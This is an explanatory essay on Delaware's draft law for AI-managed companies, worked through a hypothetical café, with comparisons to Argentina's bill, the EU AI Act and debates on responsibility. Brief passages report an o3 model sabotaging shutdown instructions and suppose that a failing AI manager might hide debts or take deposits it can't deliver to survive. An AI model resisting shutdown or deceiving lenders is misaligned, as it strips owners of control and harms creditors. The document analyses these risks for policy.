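Section 81-303 begins with a general rule that the AIC's debts belong to the AIC alone, and that nobody owes them merely by being its member. This rule doesn't depend on how much money the AIC has. A separate clause covers claimants who argue that the AIC was only the member's instrument, or that the member is liable under agency law. It blocks those arguments if the AIC was "adequately capitalized" at the time of the act or omission. To meet that test, an AIC must:

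- be able to continue as a going concern, which roughly means staying in business
- have sufficient capital for the businesses it is engaged in
- be able to pay its debts as they fall due in the ordinary course
- have assets worth more than its liabilities, including contingent ones, plus a "minimum capital amount"
- have cash, or securities that it can quickly turn into cash, at least equal to that minimum.

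The draft gives no figure for the minimum and leaves it to the Secretary of State. Failing the test lets the claimant argue that the AIC was the member's instrument, but does not make the member liable unless the claimant wins that argument. Courts seldom hold the members of an ordinary company liable in this way, but they might do so more readily for an AIC, because the member may be the only human involved and may have written the AI's instructions.

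Even if the AIC has enough capital, the member is liable for letting it do business outside its statement of purpose when they knew or should have known it was doing so. A café owner who ignored six months of reports that the AI had started trading in second-hand cars would risk liability.

The exception for fraud and wilful violations could cover more than its name suggests. The draft counts a violation as "willful" if whoever committed it "knew or should have known" that the law prohibited that kind of conduct. If the AIC committed it, the presumption about the AI's knowledge would make almost any violation wilful, including an unlawful dismissal. The founder's protection would then depend on whether they "used" the AIC for the violation, because the exception applies only to a member who did. A court could reasonably decide that leaving an AI to manage staff is not using the company to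 break employment law, but the founder would have to persuade the court of this.

The larger risk comes from sections 81-402 and 81-403, which require a member to put in enough cash at the start to capitalize the AIC adequately and to "make additional capital contributions as necessary" to keep it that way. If the member doesn't pay, any creditor can enforce the duty on the AIC's behalf. The draft sets no upper limit on these contributions and makes no exception for a member who didn't know what the AI had signed. An ordinary shareholder who has paid for their shares has no such duty.

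A member could object that the general rule in section 81-303 protects members from paying the AIC's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise". Creditors would reply that they are collecting a separate debt, which the member owes to the AIC. The creditors probably have the better argument, because otherwise the right to enforce contributions would have hardly any use.

### The café as an AIC

Suppose Delaware later opens the form to ordinary cafés, and the founder is personally the member. The café has $50,000 in cash and nothing else. If the Secretary of State sets the minimum capital amount at $20,000, the café passes the test on its first day with $30,000 to spare.

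Then the AI manager signs the $120,000 supply contract. If the price counts as a liability and the undelivered goods count for nothing, the café needs assets of more than $140,000 and is $90,000 short. But accountants often leave a contract off the balance sheet until one side has performed. The café could also argue that its assets have grown to $170,000, if the goods are worth their price. Either treatment would satisfy the comparison of assets and liabilities, but the café must also be able to pay its debts as they fall due. It can't do this with $50,000 if the full price is due in 30 days. If the supplier had agreed to $10,000 a month and the café sold enough coffee, the same contract might pass both tests.

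So the contract alone can make the company fail the capital test, depending largely on its payment terms. Whether this exposes the founder to liability again depends on when the test is applied. The founder would argue that the AIC was adequately capitalized when the AI signed. The supplier could reply that the draft applies the test "as of any date", and that on the date of signing the café had taken on a debt it couldn't pay. The supplier could also sue over a later omission, the failure to pay, when the café was plainly short of capital. A court might resist this second argument because nearly every company that leaves a large bill unpaid is short of money by then, so accepting it would mean the clause protected almost nobody from contract claims.

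The date of the dismissal also matters. If the AI dismissed the worker a week after signing the contract, the AIC was probably undercapitalized at the time, and the worker can argue that it was only the founder's instrument. If the AI dismissed the worker before signing, the AIC met the test and the clause blocks that argument.

The creditors may not need it. Once the café owes both debts, its liabilities are $160,000, and it must hold another $20,000 as minimum capital. The founder would have to contribute a little over $130,000 to meet that requirement. The creditors would take $160,000, and the founder would get back roughly $20,000 when the company closed. The founder would lose $110,000 beyond the original $50,000, the same amount a sole proprietor would lose.

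| Who the AIC's member is | Supplier receives | Worker receives | Member's final loss beyond the café's $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The founder, who must restore the capital in full | $120,000 | $40,000 | $110,000 |
| The founder, if a court refuses to order more contributions | $37,500 | $12,500 | $0 |
| The founder's own LLC, which has $10,000 left | $45,000 | $15,000 | $10,000 |

(These figures ignore legal costs and the AIC's annual tax of $1,000, which the state would collect before anyone else in an insolvency.)

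Unlike a personal guarantee, a contribution goes into the AIC, so the worker would benefit even if the supplier brought the case.

A founder who learned of the contract early might try to escape the duty to contribute by dissolving the AIC, which a member can do at any time. The draft doesn't settle whether dissolution ends that duty. Creditors would argue that the founder already owed the money on the day the AIC fell short. Jenkins (2026) reports in *Alternative Entities* that Ann Lipton, a law professor, questioned whether the new form would give owners the protection its drafters intend, and the sums above suggest that it might not.

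The last row of the table is closer to what would happen in the sandbox. Only entities organised in Delaware may apply, and the definition of an entity excludes individuals. The founder would first have to form something like an LLC, which would become the AIC's member and bear the duty to contribute in the founder's place. An applicant must prove that it is adequately capitalized when it applies, but the draft doesn't require anyone to add capital to the LLC later. As long as the founder kept the two companies properly separate, their personal risk would be capped, and creditors would be relying on whatever the LLC still had.

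The café could not join the sandbox as an ordinary café, because participants may test their AI only with other entities. It could supply coffee to offices but not sell it to passers-by. For the same reason, it probably couldn't employ the worker directly and would have to get staff through another company.

### What the draft would require of a novice

The sandbox committee must decide whether an application shows "an adequate understanding of the innovation," meaning the new use of the AI agent. The application must also show a sufficient plan to test, monitor and terminate that use while protecting the other side from failure. An applicant who can't read a balance sheet might satisfy the committee by explaining how the AI works and how to switch it off. This is still a stricter test than forming an LLC, where nobody checks what the founder understands. The applicant must also swear that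 it has the technical and operational ability to terminate the AI agent. A rejected applicant has no right of appeal.

Once the AIC exists, the member owes it duties of loyalty and care. In an ordinary company, directors owe these duties, so a founder could appoint someone else as director and remain an investor. An AIC has no directors, and the member can't hand the role to another human. The duty of care may still expose the member to less risk than it seems to. Only the member can sue in the AIC's name, so while the company is solvent, the member would have to sue themselves. The operating agreement cannot excuse bad faith, intentional misconduct or wilful violations of law, which implies that it can excuse ordinary carelessness.

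The paperwork requires more knowledge than most first-time owners have. The operating agreement must summarise the AI agent's structure, abilities and training, and the member must amend it if a change makes the summary wrong. A novice member would have to copy the provider's description and rely on the provider to announce updates. The member must also keep a signed record of their own actions in that role. If they approve a contract after reading a two-line summary, the record of that approval will be available in any later dispute.

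Payouts can also expose an inexperienced owner to liability. Either the member or the AI may decide to pay profits to the member, but not if the payment would leave the AIC without adequate capital. A member who receives an improper payment is directly liable to return it only if they knew it broke the rule. A novice who trusted the AI's calculations could therefore be allowed to keep the money under that section but still owe it under the duty to contribute.

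The member faces the hardest demand when the company loses its AI manager. The provider might go bankrupt, or withdraw its service after the AI does something alarming. The member must then designate a new AI agent within 30 days and, until they do, "must manage the business and affairs" of the AIC personally. A founder who has never placed an order would be responsible for the orders, the payroll and perhaps a dispute that the old AI caused. If the AIC has no AI agent for 30 days in a row, a creditor can ask the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, to dissolve it. The founder would then have to sell the assets and settle the debts, unless the court appointed a receiver.

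A careful founder could prepare by keeping supplier contacts and passwords outside the AI's control and arranging for a bookkeeper or a former café manager to step in. The draft requires a plan for winding down the test but not one for running the business without the AI. The committee may attach conditions to its approvals, so it could ask for that second plan.

### The judgment-proof problem

A company that can't pay for the harm it causes has too little reason to prevent it. Economists call such a company "judgment-proof", because a court can't make it pay more than it owns. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, analysed the problem under that name in 1986.

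Suppose an extra check on the AI's contracts costs $2,000 a year and lowers the yearly chance of a $160,000 loss from 5% to 3%. The check prevents an average of $3,200 of harm a year (2% of $160,000), which is more than it costs. But if the company has only $50,000 and its owner can lose nothing more, the check saves the owner an average of $1,000 a year (2% of $50,000). An owner who thinks only about money will skip it, and the supplier and the worker will bear most of the extra risk.

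Suppose a company has assets *A*, the possible harm is *H*, and a precaution lowers the probability of harm by *d*. If *A* is smaller than *H*, the precaution is worth up to *d* × *H* to everyone together but only *d* × *A* to the owner. In the example, the $2,000 check pays for itself only if the owner has at least $100,000 at stake. A capital requirement can therefore improve behaviour even if it is too small to cover the whole loss.

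The incentive has to affect someone who can act on it. In an AI-managed company, that is mainly the founder, who sets spending limits, and the provider, who can change the model. It is uncertain whether the incentive also affects the AI. Anthropic told its AI shopkeeper that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. An AI that faithfully tried to avoid bankruptcy would, like an owner whose risk is capped, have no reason to prefer a balance of minus $1 to one of minus $100,000, since both would mean bankruptcy.

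State Representative Frank Burns fears that Delaware's liability protections will "encourage riskier models to be used", according to Delaware Public Media's *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies*. The draft's safeguard against this is its capital test. The duty to replenish the company's capital is a stronger safeguard than a single deposit would be, because it keeps the member's own money at stake. But it is weaker if the member is an LLC with few assets, which the sandbox rules allow once the state has approved the application.

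The right minimum is also hard to set. A $20,000 minimum would stop the café from ever spending two fifths of its opening cash. A $160,000 minimum would protect the supplier and the worker, but few novices could afford to open. A single figure would also suit neither a software consultancy nor a chemicals dealer. The draft partly deals with this by requiring "sufficient capital" for the particular business, but a first-time owner would struggle to say how much is sufficient. Fasken asks whether some types of business need higher minimums, and whether the state should also require insurance or a guarantee from a parent company. The draft allows an AIC to insure its members' liability but doesn't require any insurance.

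Suppliers would have trouble checking the capital themselves, because the certificate of formation gives no figure for it and the draft keeps the records that participants submit to the state confidential. Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, identifies this secrecy as a problem for accountability. An AIC must tell suppliers about the liability shield before dealing with them, so a cautious supplier could ask for payment in advance. But a supplier might learn that an AIC had failed the capital test only after suing it.

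### The dispute over the draft

David Hoffman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, called the AIC "a solution in search of a problem" and was concerned about "outsourcing liability", according to WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’*. Patibanda-Sanchez replied to such criticism, "We're not trying to shield liability", and said the aim was to define who would be liable. But John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the corporate lawyer who was the draft's principal author, told Spotlight Delaware that the reason to enter the sandbox would be to test an autonomous entity with a liability shield, as with any limited liability company, which is hard to reconcile with Patibanda-Sanchez's reply.

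The draft gives some support to both descriptions. It names a responsible member and requires a log, which ordinary company law does not demand of an AI-managed business, but it also protects that member from most direct claims. The first half of Hoffman's objection seems stronger than the second. A founder can already use an AI in an ordinary LLC, with limited liability and no open-ended duty to add money, so it isn't obvious why they would choose the AIC. The AIC does let participants ask for exemptions from particular Delaware laws, and it would remove doubts about whether an AI may legally manage a company. That certainty might matter to a large technology firm, though probably not to a café owner.

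Andrew Baker, a law professor at the University of California, told the Financial Times that he expects "an overly generous liability shield" and that nobody has given a good policy reason for it, according to TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run*. He seems wrong about a member who is an individual, since the duty to contribute, on its face, could leave the founder as exposed as a sole proprietor. But he has a point when a company sets up a thinly funded LLC to be the member.

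Christopher Bruner, a business law professor at the University of Georgia, told WHYY that Delaware had no "overarching regulatory plan" for the fallout from AI-governed companies. He hoped the officials who control admission would keep out hazardous businesses, but saw nothing in the proposal to guarantee it. The draft does keep criminal and consumer protection law in force, let each state agency veto exemptions from its own rules, and allow an official to suspend a participant at once and order its AIC to dissolve. But the only business it bans outright is banking. When Spotlight Delaware asked Zeberkiewicz whether an AI company could run something as risky as a small nuclear power plant, he chuckled, said "fair enough" and added that he didn't believe a company would do that in the real world.

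State Representative Krista Griffith, who sits on the subcommittee that worked on the draft, answers that its members spent a lot of time on protecting Delawareans. She told Delaware Public Media that AICs in the sandbox won't deal with the general public, which matches the June draft, and that an attorney would review their logs, which the draft doesn't require. Fasken describes a sandbox where each AI's limits are encoded before launch and the AI checks every planned action against them. That would be valuable protection for an owner who can't judge contracts, but the draft doesn't require it either. The committee could add both requirements by rule.

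The most prominent critic is James Comer, a Kentucky Republican who chairs the House of Representatives' oversight committee. In late October 2026 he wrote to Governor Matt Meyer that the plan could "protect powerful AI companies and their investors from responsibility for reckless harmful actions". WHYY's *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware’s lack of transparency* reports that the letter also warned of regulatory capture, in which hidden interests use state rules to lock out competitors, and demanded documents by November 9. Delaware had announced the plan as a partnership led by Nay's company, and Delaware Public Media reports that the state paid the company $10,000 for consulting in September. Meyer questioned the timing of the letter, which arrived days before an election. Democrats then won the House by at least 259 seats to 173 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November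 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), so Comer will lose the chair in January.

Delaware has a financial interest in the outcome. Company taxes and fees bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue, and Patibanda-Sanchez told a June meeting that a new type of entity would be "a huge benefit". This is a reason to be cautious about letting the same official set the minimum capital, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong. A low minimum would attract more AICs, while many of the losses might fall on suppliers in other states.

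Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that without a careful Delaware experiment, business will move offshore, onto anonymous systems that no court can reach. That worry has some basis, since Argentina's president, Javier Milei, has proposed companies without humans. But Fasken reports that critics call this a false choice, because a state can also keep AI inside companies that humans run. The critics add that managers behave well partly because they could lose their job, reputation or liberty, and an AIC might employ nobody who could lose any of these.

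As of early December 2026, no legislator has introduced the draft in the General Assembly, which returns in January 2027. According to Griffith, the state's AI Commission still had questions about the draft in late October and hadn't sent it on. Because the draft imposes a tax and fees, three fifths of the members of each house must vote for it. If it passes, the sandbox would run for 30 months and each test could last up to 24 months. The act would expire 36 months after enactment unless the legislature extended it. Patibanda-Sanchez hopes to move the AIC out of the sandbox and into Delaware's permanent law if the trial goes well. Individuals could then become members in their own names, and they would be personally responsible for continuing to add capital.

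## The view that a capable human must stay in charge

Some critics argue that ordinary companies stay roughly honest because their managers fear losing their job, reputation or liberty, and that an AI-run company lacks this safeguard. In their view, making the owner liable or setting aside capital doesn't replace it, because both put pressure on someone other than the decision-maker. They would let an AI do much of the work, but only under a human who understands the business well enough to overrule it.

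The lawyer Rahul Matthan argues for this view in a July 2026 column for the Indian newspaper Mint. He says limited liability succeeded because it protected shareholders but left the people who ran a company answerable for what it did. His example is the British East India Company, which raised Bengal's land tax from about a tenth of a farmer's earnings to nearly half and kept collecting it through a famine that killed an estimated 10 million people. Parliament then pursued the men in charge, summoning Robert Clive to account for his fortune and putting Warren Hastings on trial for seven years.

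The history supports Matthan less than he suggests. The House of Commons praised Clive's services in the end, and the House of Lords acquitted Hastings. Parliament took away the company's rule over India in 1858, but that punished the company rather than any person. The Irish Times' *Argentina's AI chief executives are a scary thought* (2026) notes that the Dutch East India Company, which humans also ran, slaughtered the people of the Banda Islands for resisting its trade monopoly. Fear of punishment restrains managers only if someone is likely to punish them. A café's director today is much easier to hold to account than a colonial governor was, so the argument may work better for small companies than for the colonial companies its supporters cite.

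### Milei and Harari

In early June 2026, Argentina's president, Javier Milei, proposed "non-human corporations" in the *Financial Times*. AI agents or robots would run these companies, which could have human shareholders but wouldn't need any. Milei compared the idea to the founding of the Dutch East India Company in 1602, which he said introduced limited liability and "unleashed capitalism's full potential" (Buenos Aires Times, 2026).

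The historian Yuval Noah Harari answered in the same newspaper a few days later, and La Nación's *Yuval Harari cuestionó a Milei por su iniciativa* (2026) quotes him at length. Harari argues that human chief executives want their company to succeed and fear bankruptcy, but as biological beings they care even more about their freedom and fear ten years in prison. In his view, an AI chief executive would have only the corporate concerns, so prison would mean nothing to it. Bankruptcy would amount to its disappearance, which he presumes it would do anything to avoid.

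In his official reply, *Legal personhood for AI companies* (Presidencia de la Nación, 2026), Milei argues that the law already punishes companies as well as people. It could dissolve AI-run companies, seize their assets or hold them liable, as it can with any other company. He adds that humans look for loopholes too, and that nobody proposed abolishing companies after Enron. He also sees a contradiction in Harari's argument, because if bankruptcy is death for an AI, the AI has more at stake than an executive who risks prison, so it should keep strictly within the law and avoid risk.

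The contradiction is less serious than Milei thinks, because fear of bankruptcy encourages caution only while a company is healthy. The café with $50,000 in cash and $160,000 in debts is already failing. The honest course is to stop trading, which would probably end the company. An AI manager that cared only about the company's survival would have a reason to hide the debts from a lender, or to take deposits for catering it couldn't deliver, because the company would be no worse off if the gamble failed. Human directors face the same temptation, but a court can ban or imprison them for fraud even after the company has gone.

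Matthan replies to Milei that penalties on a company work only if someone cares about them. He argues that a fine deters because the company's workers or owners feel the loss, whereas an AI feels nothing. He mentions a 2025 test in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown instructions in 79 of 100 trials, but he attributes this to how developers had trained the model and doesn't think the law could use it to deter an AI. The origin of the behaviour seems less important than he suggests, because a trained aversion to being shut down would deter an AI as well as an instinct would, if it were reliable. But nobody can yet predict how a given model will respond to the prospect of a fine, and a model that resists shutdown is also harder for its owner to correct.

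Both sides were arguing about companies that might have no owner. If the café pays a fine, its founder loses money, and the founder can change the AI's instructions or turn the AI off. Milei's reply is therefore stronger for a company with an owner than for the companies he proposed, though it still depends on the owner knowing what to change.

### What became of the Argentine plan

The bill was less radical than the article. It reached Congress on May 29, 2026, according to *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*, a summary by the law firm Marval. A company could operate through AI agents, with no employees, if its name included the word "Automated". But according to CNA's *Argentina's plan for AI-run companies can't avoid humans*, the company would need a human administrator to oversee its operations and would be liable for any damage its AI did. Lawrence Cunningham,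 who directs a corporate governance centre at the University of Delaware, told the news agency that it would be "too wild a first step to dispense with human agency entirely".

The most autonomous form in Argentina's bill is a decentralised autonomous organisation, whose members vote with digital tokens and whose rules run as software on a blockchain. According to legal analyses described in The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026), even this organisation would need a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability for the obligations the organisation took on when it was formed.

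These humans didn't satisfy the bill's opponents, and more than 30 civil society organisations asked the Senate to remove automated companies from the bill. Minuto Uno's *Sociedades automatizadas y DAOs en la mira* reports their complaint that the bill would leave a single nominal representative, "una figura de fachada" (a figurehead), while an AI made the decisions.

In August Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing bloc in the Senate, promised to make the responsibility stricter. El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) reports that the company's administration would have to include at least one responsible person with the competence ("idoneidad") to control the automated systems. This would have answered the complaint about figureheads, but Bullrich referred to "physical" persons in one remark and to a legal entity in another, so it is unclear whether that person must be human. A company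 can't be imprisoned, so if one could fill the role, the people who rely on fear of prison would have gained nothing.

C5N's *Distintas ONGs piden frenar las sociedades automatizadas* reports that the promised changes had still not appeared when the organisations wrote to Bullrich. About four months after the bill reached the Senate, no debate had been scheduled, according to Ámbito's *El Gobierno avanzó con varias de las modificaciones que propuso en junio* (2026). Milei then called Congress into a special session for December, which may consider only the subjects he lists. El Litoral's *Con Presupuesto y reforma electoral en la mira* (2026) gives all 11 subjects, and the companies bill is not among them. Unless Milei adds it, Congress cannot pass the bill before 2027.

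### Laws that already require a human

An AI can't be a director under Delaware's General Corporation Law or Britain's Companies Act 2006. Section 141 of the Delaware law requires every director to be a natural person, meaning a human. Section 155 of the British act requires at least one director to be a natural person and lets other companies serve as the rest.

But the human these laws require does not have to be capable. A British director must be at least 16 and must not be under a ban, and since November 2025 new directors have had to prove their identity to the companies register. Nobody checks whether they can read a balance sheet. Courts consider competence only after creditors have lost their money, when they ask what a careful director would have done, as in *Francis*.

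These laws also don't require directors to run the business themselves. In Delaware, a corporation's affairs must be managed "by or under the direction of" its board, so the board may hand daily operations to an AI manager and direct it. No court seems to have decided how much attention counts as directing.

LLCs have more freedom. A Delaware LLC needs no board, and its manager can be another company. Its operating agreement can remove most of the duties a manager would otherwise owe, though not the obligation of good faith and fair dealing implied in every contract. Under the statute, the manager is still meant to be a "person" of some kind, and software isn't one. An owner who wants an AI to decide everything has to rely on Shawn Bayern's kind of operating agreement. Delaware's draft bill would make that workaround unnecessary.

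### An AI with a seat on the board

Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, went further than most company laws seem to allow by putting an AI on its board. Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025) introduced SKAI, a neural network that analyses regulations and the board's decisions since 2008, as a "digital independent member" with voting rights. Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov, who chairs the board, then held the first meeting in which SKAI took part. According to Ospanov in *AI joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board of Directors*, the fund's only shareholder appointed SKAI. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* lists SKAI after seven humans, and KASE's *Composition of SWF Samruk-Kazyna's Board of Directors changed* (2026), a stock exchange notice, counts "eight people", which seems to include the software.

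SKAI's legal standing is doubtful. Kazakhstan's general law on joint-stock companies reserves board seats for natural persons, although the fund also has its own special law. SKAI's vote could change a result only when the seven humans were almost evenly split, and the losing side would then have an obvious reason to challenge the vote.

Other firms have been more careful with the title. In 2024 International Holding Company, a conglomerate in Abu Dhabi, made an AI called Aiden Insight a non-voting observer on its board. Both boards have several experienced humans who can ignore the software's advice. An AI manager that signs contracts itself, under a sole director who has never run a business, is in nearly the opposite position.

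### The EU's demand for competent overseers

Article 26 of the European Union's AI Act requires a business that uses a "high-risk" AI system to assign oversight of it to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", and to support them. Article 14 requires the system's design to let these people understand its limits, override its output, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily. The Act doesn't define competence or specify a qualification, and for most systems it doesn't require a human to approve each decision.

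Whether an AI manager counts as high-risk depends on what it does. Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses. Those under employment include recruiting people, deciding on promotion or dismissal, allocating tasks based on workers' behaviour or personal traits, and monitoring their performance.

| What the café's AI manager does | High-risk under the employment heading? |
|---|---|
| Orders stock and sets prices | No |
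| Ranks job applicants or chooses whom to hire | Yes |
| Dismisses a worker | Yes |
| Writes a rota from the hours staff say they can work | Probably not |
| Gives the best shifts to whoever it rates as fastest | Yes |

Narrow procedural tasks, such as sorting applications by date, are exempt unless the AI builds profiles of people. So the oversight rule would cover the dismissal but not the $120,000 supply contract, however ruinous the contract was.

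The café's founder could be the overseer if they had the competence. Overseeing a dismissal would presumably require knowing some employment law and understanding how language models go wrong. Otherwise the café would have to find someone else and give that person the power to stop the AI. For a small firm, the maximum fine for breaking this rule is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is lower.

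A novice could also take on much heavier duties by accident. Whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, which the provider normally sets in its instructions and advertising. Under Article 25, someone who changes that purpose so that the system becomes high-risk takes over the provider's obligations, including technical documentation and risk management. A founder who bought a general-purpose agent for bookkeeping and then told it to hire a barista might have done this.

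The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026. In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including employment. Until then, a worker in Stockholm or Berlin has to rely mainly on ordinary employment law and the EU's data protection regulation, which already gives people the right, with exceptions, not to have a computer alone make decisions that seriously affect them.

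### The responsibility gap

A legislature can always make someone responsible for what a machine does, but in *The responsibility gap* (2004) the philosopher Andreas Matthias asked whether that would be fair. We usually think it fair to blame people for a machine's acts only if they could foresee them and had enough control to prevent them. The operator of an ordinary machine meets this condition, and the manufacturer may be to blame if the machine departs from its specification. But a machine that learns can change its own rules of behaviour in use, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator controls them. Matthias concluded that nobody can fairly be blamed for some of the acts of such machines, and that society must either give them up or accept this gap in responsibility.

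Today's AI managers only partly fit his description. The underlying model usually doesn't learn from the café's business in the sense he meant, because its training ends before the café opens. But its notes and the messages it receives change what it does, and even its developers can't predict its decisions in detail. The founder wrote a few lines of instructions and had no idea that an order for $120,000 was coming.

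One reply is that the founder controlled the earlier decision. They gave an unpredictable system the power to sign contracts of any size, and anyone could have foreseen that it might sign a bad one. We judge a driver who falls asleep at the wheel the same way, since they couldn't control the car while asleep but could have pulled over earlier. The reply works well for the café's contract, which a spending limit would have prevented. It is weaker when the founder set sensible limits and checked the reports, but the AI manager still caused harm in a way nobody had thought of.

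The gap also matters less for compensation than for blame. A legislature could make a company pay for its AI's mistakes, as employers already pay for their employees' mistakes. The supplier can then be compensated even if nobody is at fault. But people who have been badly hurt want to see a guilty person punished, and there may be no suitable person to punish. The philosopher John Danaher called this a "retribution gap" in 2016 and worried that the people harmed would look for a scapegoat.

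### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes cases in which a highly automated system fails. The blame tends to fall on the nearest human, even if that person had little control over what happened, and the technology keeps its reputation. She compares these human operators to the front of a car, which is built to crumple to protect the people inside.

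One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly the aircraft by hand at high altitude and stalled it. Much of the commentary blamed the pilots. Elish doesn't deny that they made mistakes, but she points out that automation had left them with less practice at manual flying, and that they then had to take control when it was hardest to use.

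An Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, and the case shows how the law can divide the blame. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation. Vasquez was not blameless, since investigators found that she had been looking at a phone. But Uber had designed a job of watching a car drive itself for hours, and it had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own system was driving.

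A nominal owner could end up in the same position. Suppose the café's AI manager sends the founder 40 approval requests a day, each with a confidently worded summary, and the founder approves them all because none looks wrong. When one turns out to be an unlawful dismissal, the founder is the only person the court can reach, and the provider can point to the record of the founder's approval.

Pilots and safety drivers are employees who work with the equipment they are given, but the founder chose the AI manager, set its powers and would have kept the profits. It is fair to hold the founder responsible for those choices, though less fair to blame them for the dismissal as if they had planned it. Elish's objection applies fully to someone who made no such choices, such as a student paid $200 a month to be the registered director of a company that someone else set up.

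### Whether a human at the head closes the gap

A nominal owner gives the court someone to punish and creditors one more person to sue. This may be useful even if the owner is ignorant, because the risk of punishment or a lawsuit could make them ask for help. But an owner who can't tell a good decision from a merely plausible one can't explain the AI's reasons or correct its mistakes. By Matthias's argument, such an owner closes the responsibility gap only as far as their knowledge and control extend, so they can answer for the spending limit but perhaps not for an obscure clause in a lease.

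A competence requirement would extend that knowledge and strengthen the argument from fear. A ban on being a director would matter little to a novice who never wants to run a company again, whereas a licensed professional overseer could lose a livelihood. The overseer's duties could follow iProfesional's *¿Puede una empresa dejar sus decisiones en manos de la inteligencia artificial?*, a legal commentary on the Argentine bill, which suggests that the more autonomous the AI, the greater the duty to audit it and to have somebody who can explain why it made a particular decision.

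Small businesses already follow rules like this for some activities. In England and Wales, a café that sells alcohol must normally name a supervisor who holds a personal licence, and applicants for the licence usually have to pass a short course first. The owner can take the course or employ someone who has. A similar rule could require a qualified person to be in charge of an AI manager that hires and dismisses staff or borrows money, but let anyone be in charge of an AI that only orders milk. This would exclude far fewer first-time owners than requiring every director to pass an exam.

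However, an overseer paid $50 an hour for five hours a week would cost $13,000 a year. That is much less than a manager's salary, but it could be the whole profit of a small café. The first owners to be priced out would be those who would gain most from an AI manager because they can't afford a human one.

Competence wouldn't help much without time and authority. The pilots of Flight 447 had thousands of hours of experience and still failed to prevent the crash. A qualified overseer who saw the café's supply contract the day after the AI signed it could do little more than explain its problems to the founder. Owners would also want the cheapest overseer they could find, and someone who oversaw 200 companies in a 40-hour week would have 12 minutes for each. India's company law limits a person to 20 directorships, and a rule on AI overseers would probably need a similar limit to keep qualified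 people from becoming figureheads.

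## The view that the AI's providers should share responsibility

A qualified overseer can stop an AI manager but can't fix the flaw behind its mistakes. Suppose the café's AI signed the $120,000 contract because it tends to ignore the bank balance when a supplier writes persuasively. It probably has the same flaw in every other company it runs, and only a provider can fix that. People who want providers to share the liability argue that a novice who buys a finished management service controls very little of it. The provider chose the model, decided which actions need approval by default, and can quickly change either.

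The argument is older than AI. In 1944 the Supreme Court of California decided the case of Gladys Escola, a waitress whose hand was badly cut when a Coca-Cola bottle burst. Justice Roger Traynor argued that manufacturers should pay for injuries from defective products even if nobody can prove carelessness, because they can anticipate hazards that the public can't, and can insure against the cost and spread it over all their customers. The court adopted this view in 1963. If one AI-managed company in 1,000 had a loss like the café's $160,000 each year, a provider could cover all of these losses for $160 per customer per year.

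The café's founder is more like the restaurant that bought the bottles than like the waitress, because the founder chose the product and hoped to profit from it. The supplier and the worker are more like the waitress. So the argument is stronger for making providers compensate outsiders than for making them refund the owner.

### What Polsia sells

Polsia advertises "AI that runs your company while you sleep" in *Polsia*, its listing on Product Hunt, a site where start-ups present new products. The service plans, writes code, does the marketing and handles operations. TBPN Digest's *Polsia* (2026), which summarizes a March interview with the founder, gives a price of $49 a month and mentions customers who sell advertising services, AI receptionists and lead capture for offline businesses. Polsia also takes 20% of each company's revenue, according to another interview, Mixergy's *This AI generates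 $689K*.

The founder, who appears as both Ben Broca and Ben Cera, estimates that the AI does about 80% of the operational work, including engineering, customer support and pricing. Humans supply the rest, which he describes as taste, positioning and an audience. His list does not include checking contracts or employment law.

The figures for Polsia's size come from Broca or his software. He claimed 500 customers in March. The newsletter writer henrythe9th later put the number of companies at more than 5,900 in *How a Solo Founder Cloned Himself With AI*, but explained that most of the material came from Polsia's own AI agent. Chowdhry's *Polsia* relies on Broca's LinkedIn post in reporting that the firm raised $30 million at a $250 million valuation.

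The Product Hunt page claims more than 500 companies and $450,000 in annual recurring revenue. Even if these figures are right, they suggest that most of the companies are tiny. Subscriptions from 500 companies would bring in $294,000 a year. If the other $156,000 all came from the 20% share, the average company would be taking in about $1,560 a year. Businesses this small could not pay for a bookkeeper, let alone a professional overseer.

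Broca's statements suggest that Polsia's staff do little oversight either. He says the firm has "one human" and no employees, and he commented on Product Hunt that the AI was managing more than 400 companies and answering support requests "all without me". He can presumably inspect or stop any of them, but a 40-hour week spent only on that would give him about 24 seconds for each of 5,900 companies. Customers may not see much more. One prospective user asked on the same site where to find the "engine" of their page and whether every change would need a written request.

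### Whether a revenue share makes the provider a partner

Polsia's 20% share of revenue is probably just a fee, though it makes the provider look a little like a co-owner. A provider that was legally a partner could owe the whole $160,000 once the café's cash ran out. Under the partnership statutes of most American states and Britain's Partnership Act 1890, people who carry on a business together for profit can become partners without meaning to. A share of the profits is evidence of a partnership under these statutes, but a share of gross revenue doesn't create one by itself. American law also generally makes an exception for profits paid in return for services.

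The provider's control over the company is a more promising argument for shared responsibility. In 1981 the Minnesota Supreme Court held the grain trader Cargill liable for about $2 million that a small grain company owed to farmers. Cargill had financed the company and come to control much of its operations, so the court treated the company as Cargill's agent. A provider whose software chooses the suppliers and the staff has more daily control than Cargill did. But the grain company was largely buying grain for Cargill, whereas the café does business for its founder. A court could reasonably decide that this difference matters more than the provider's control.

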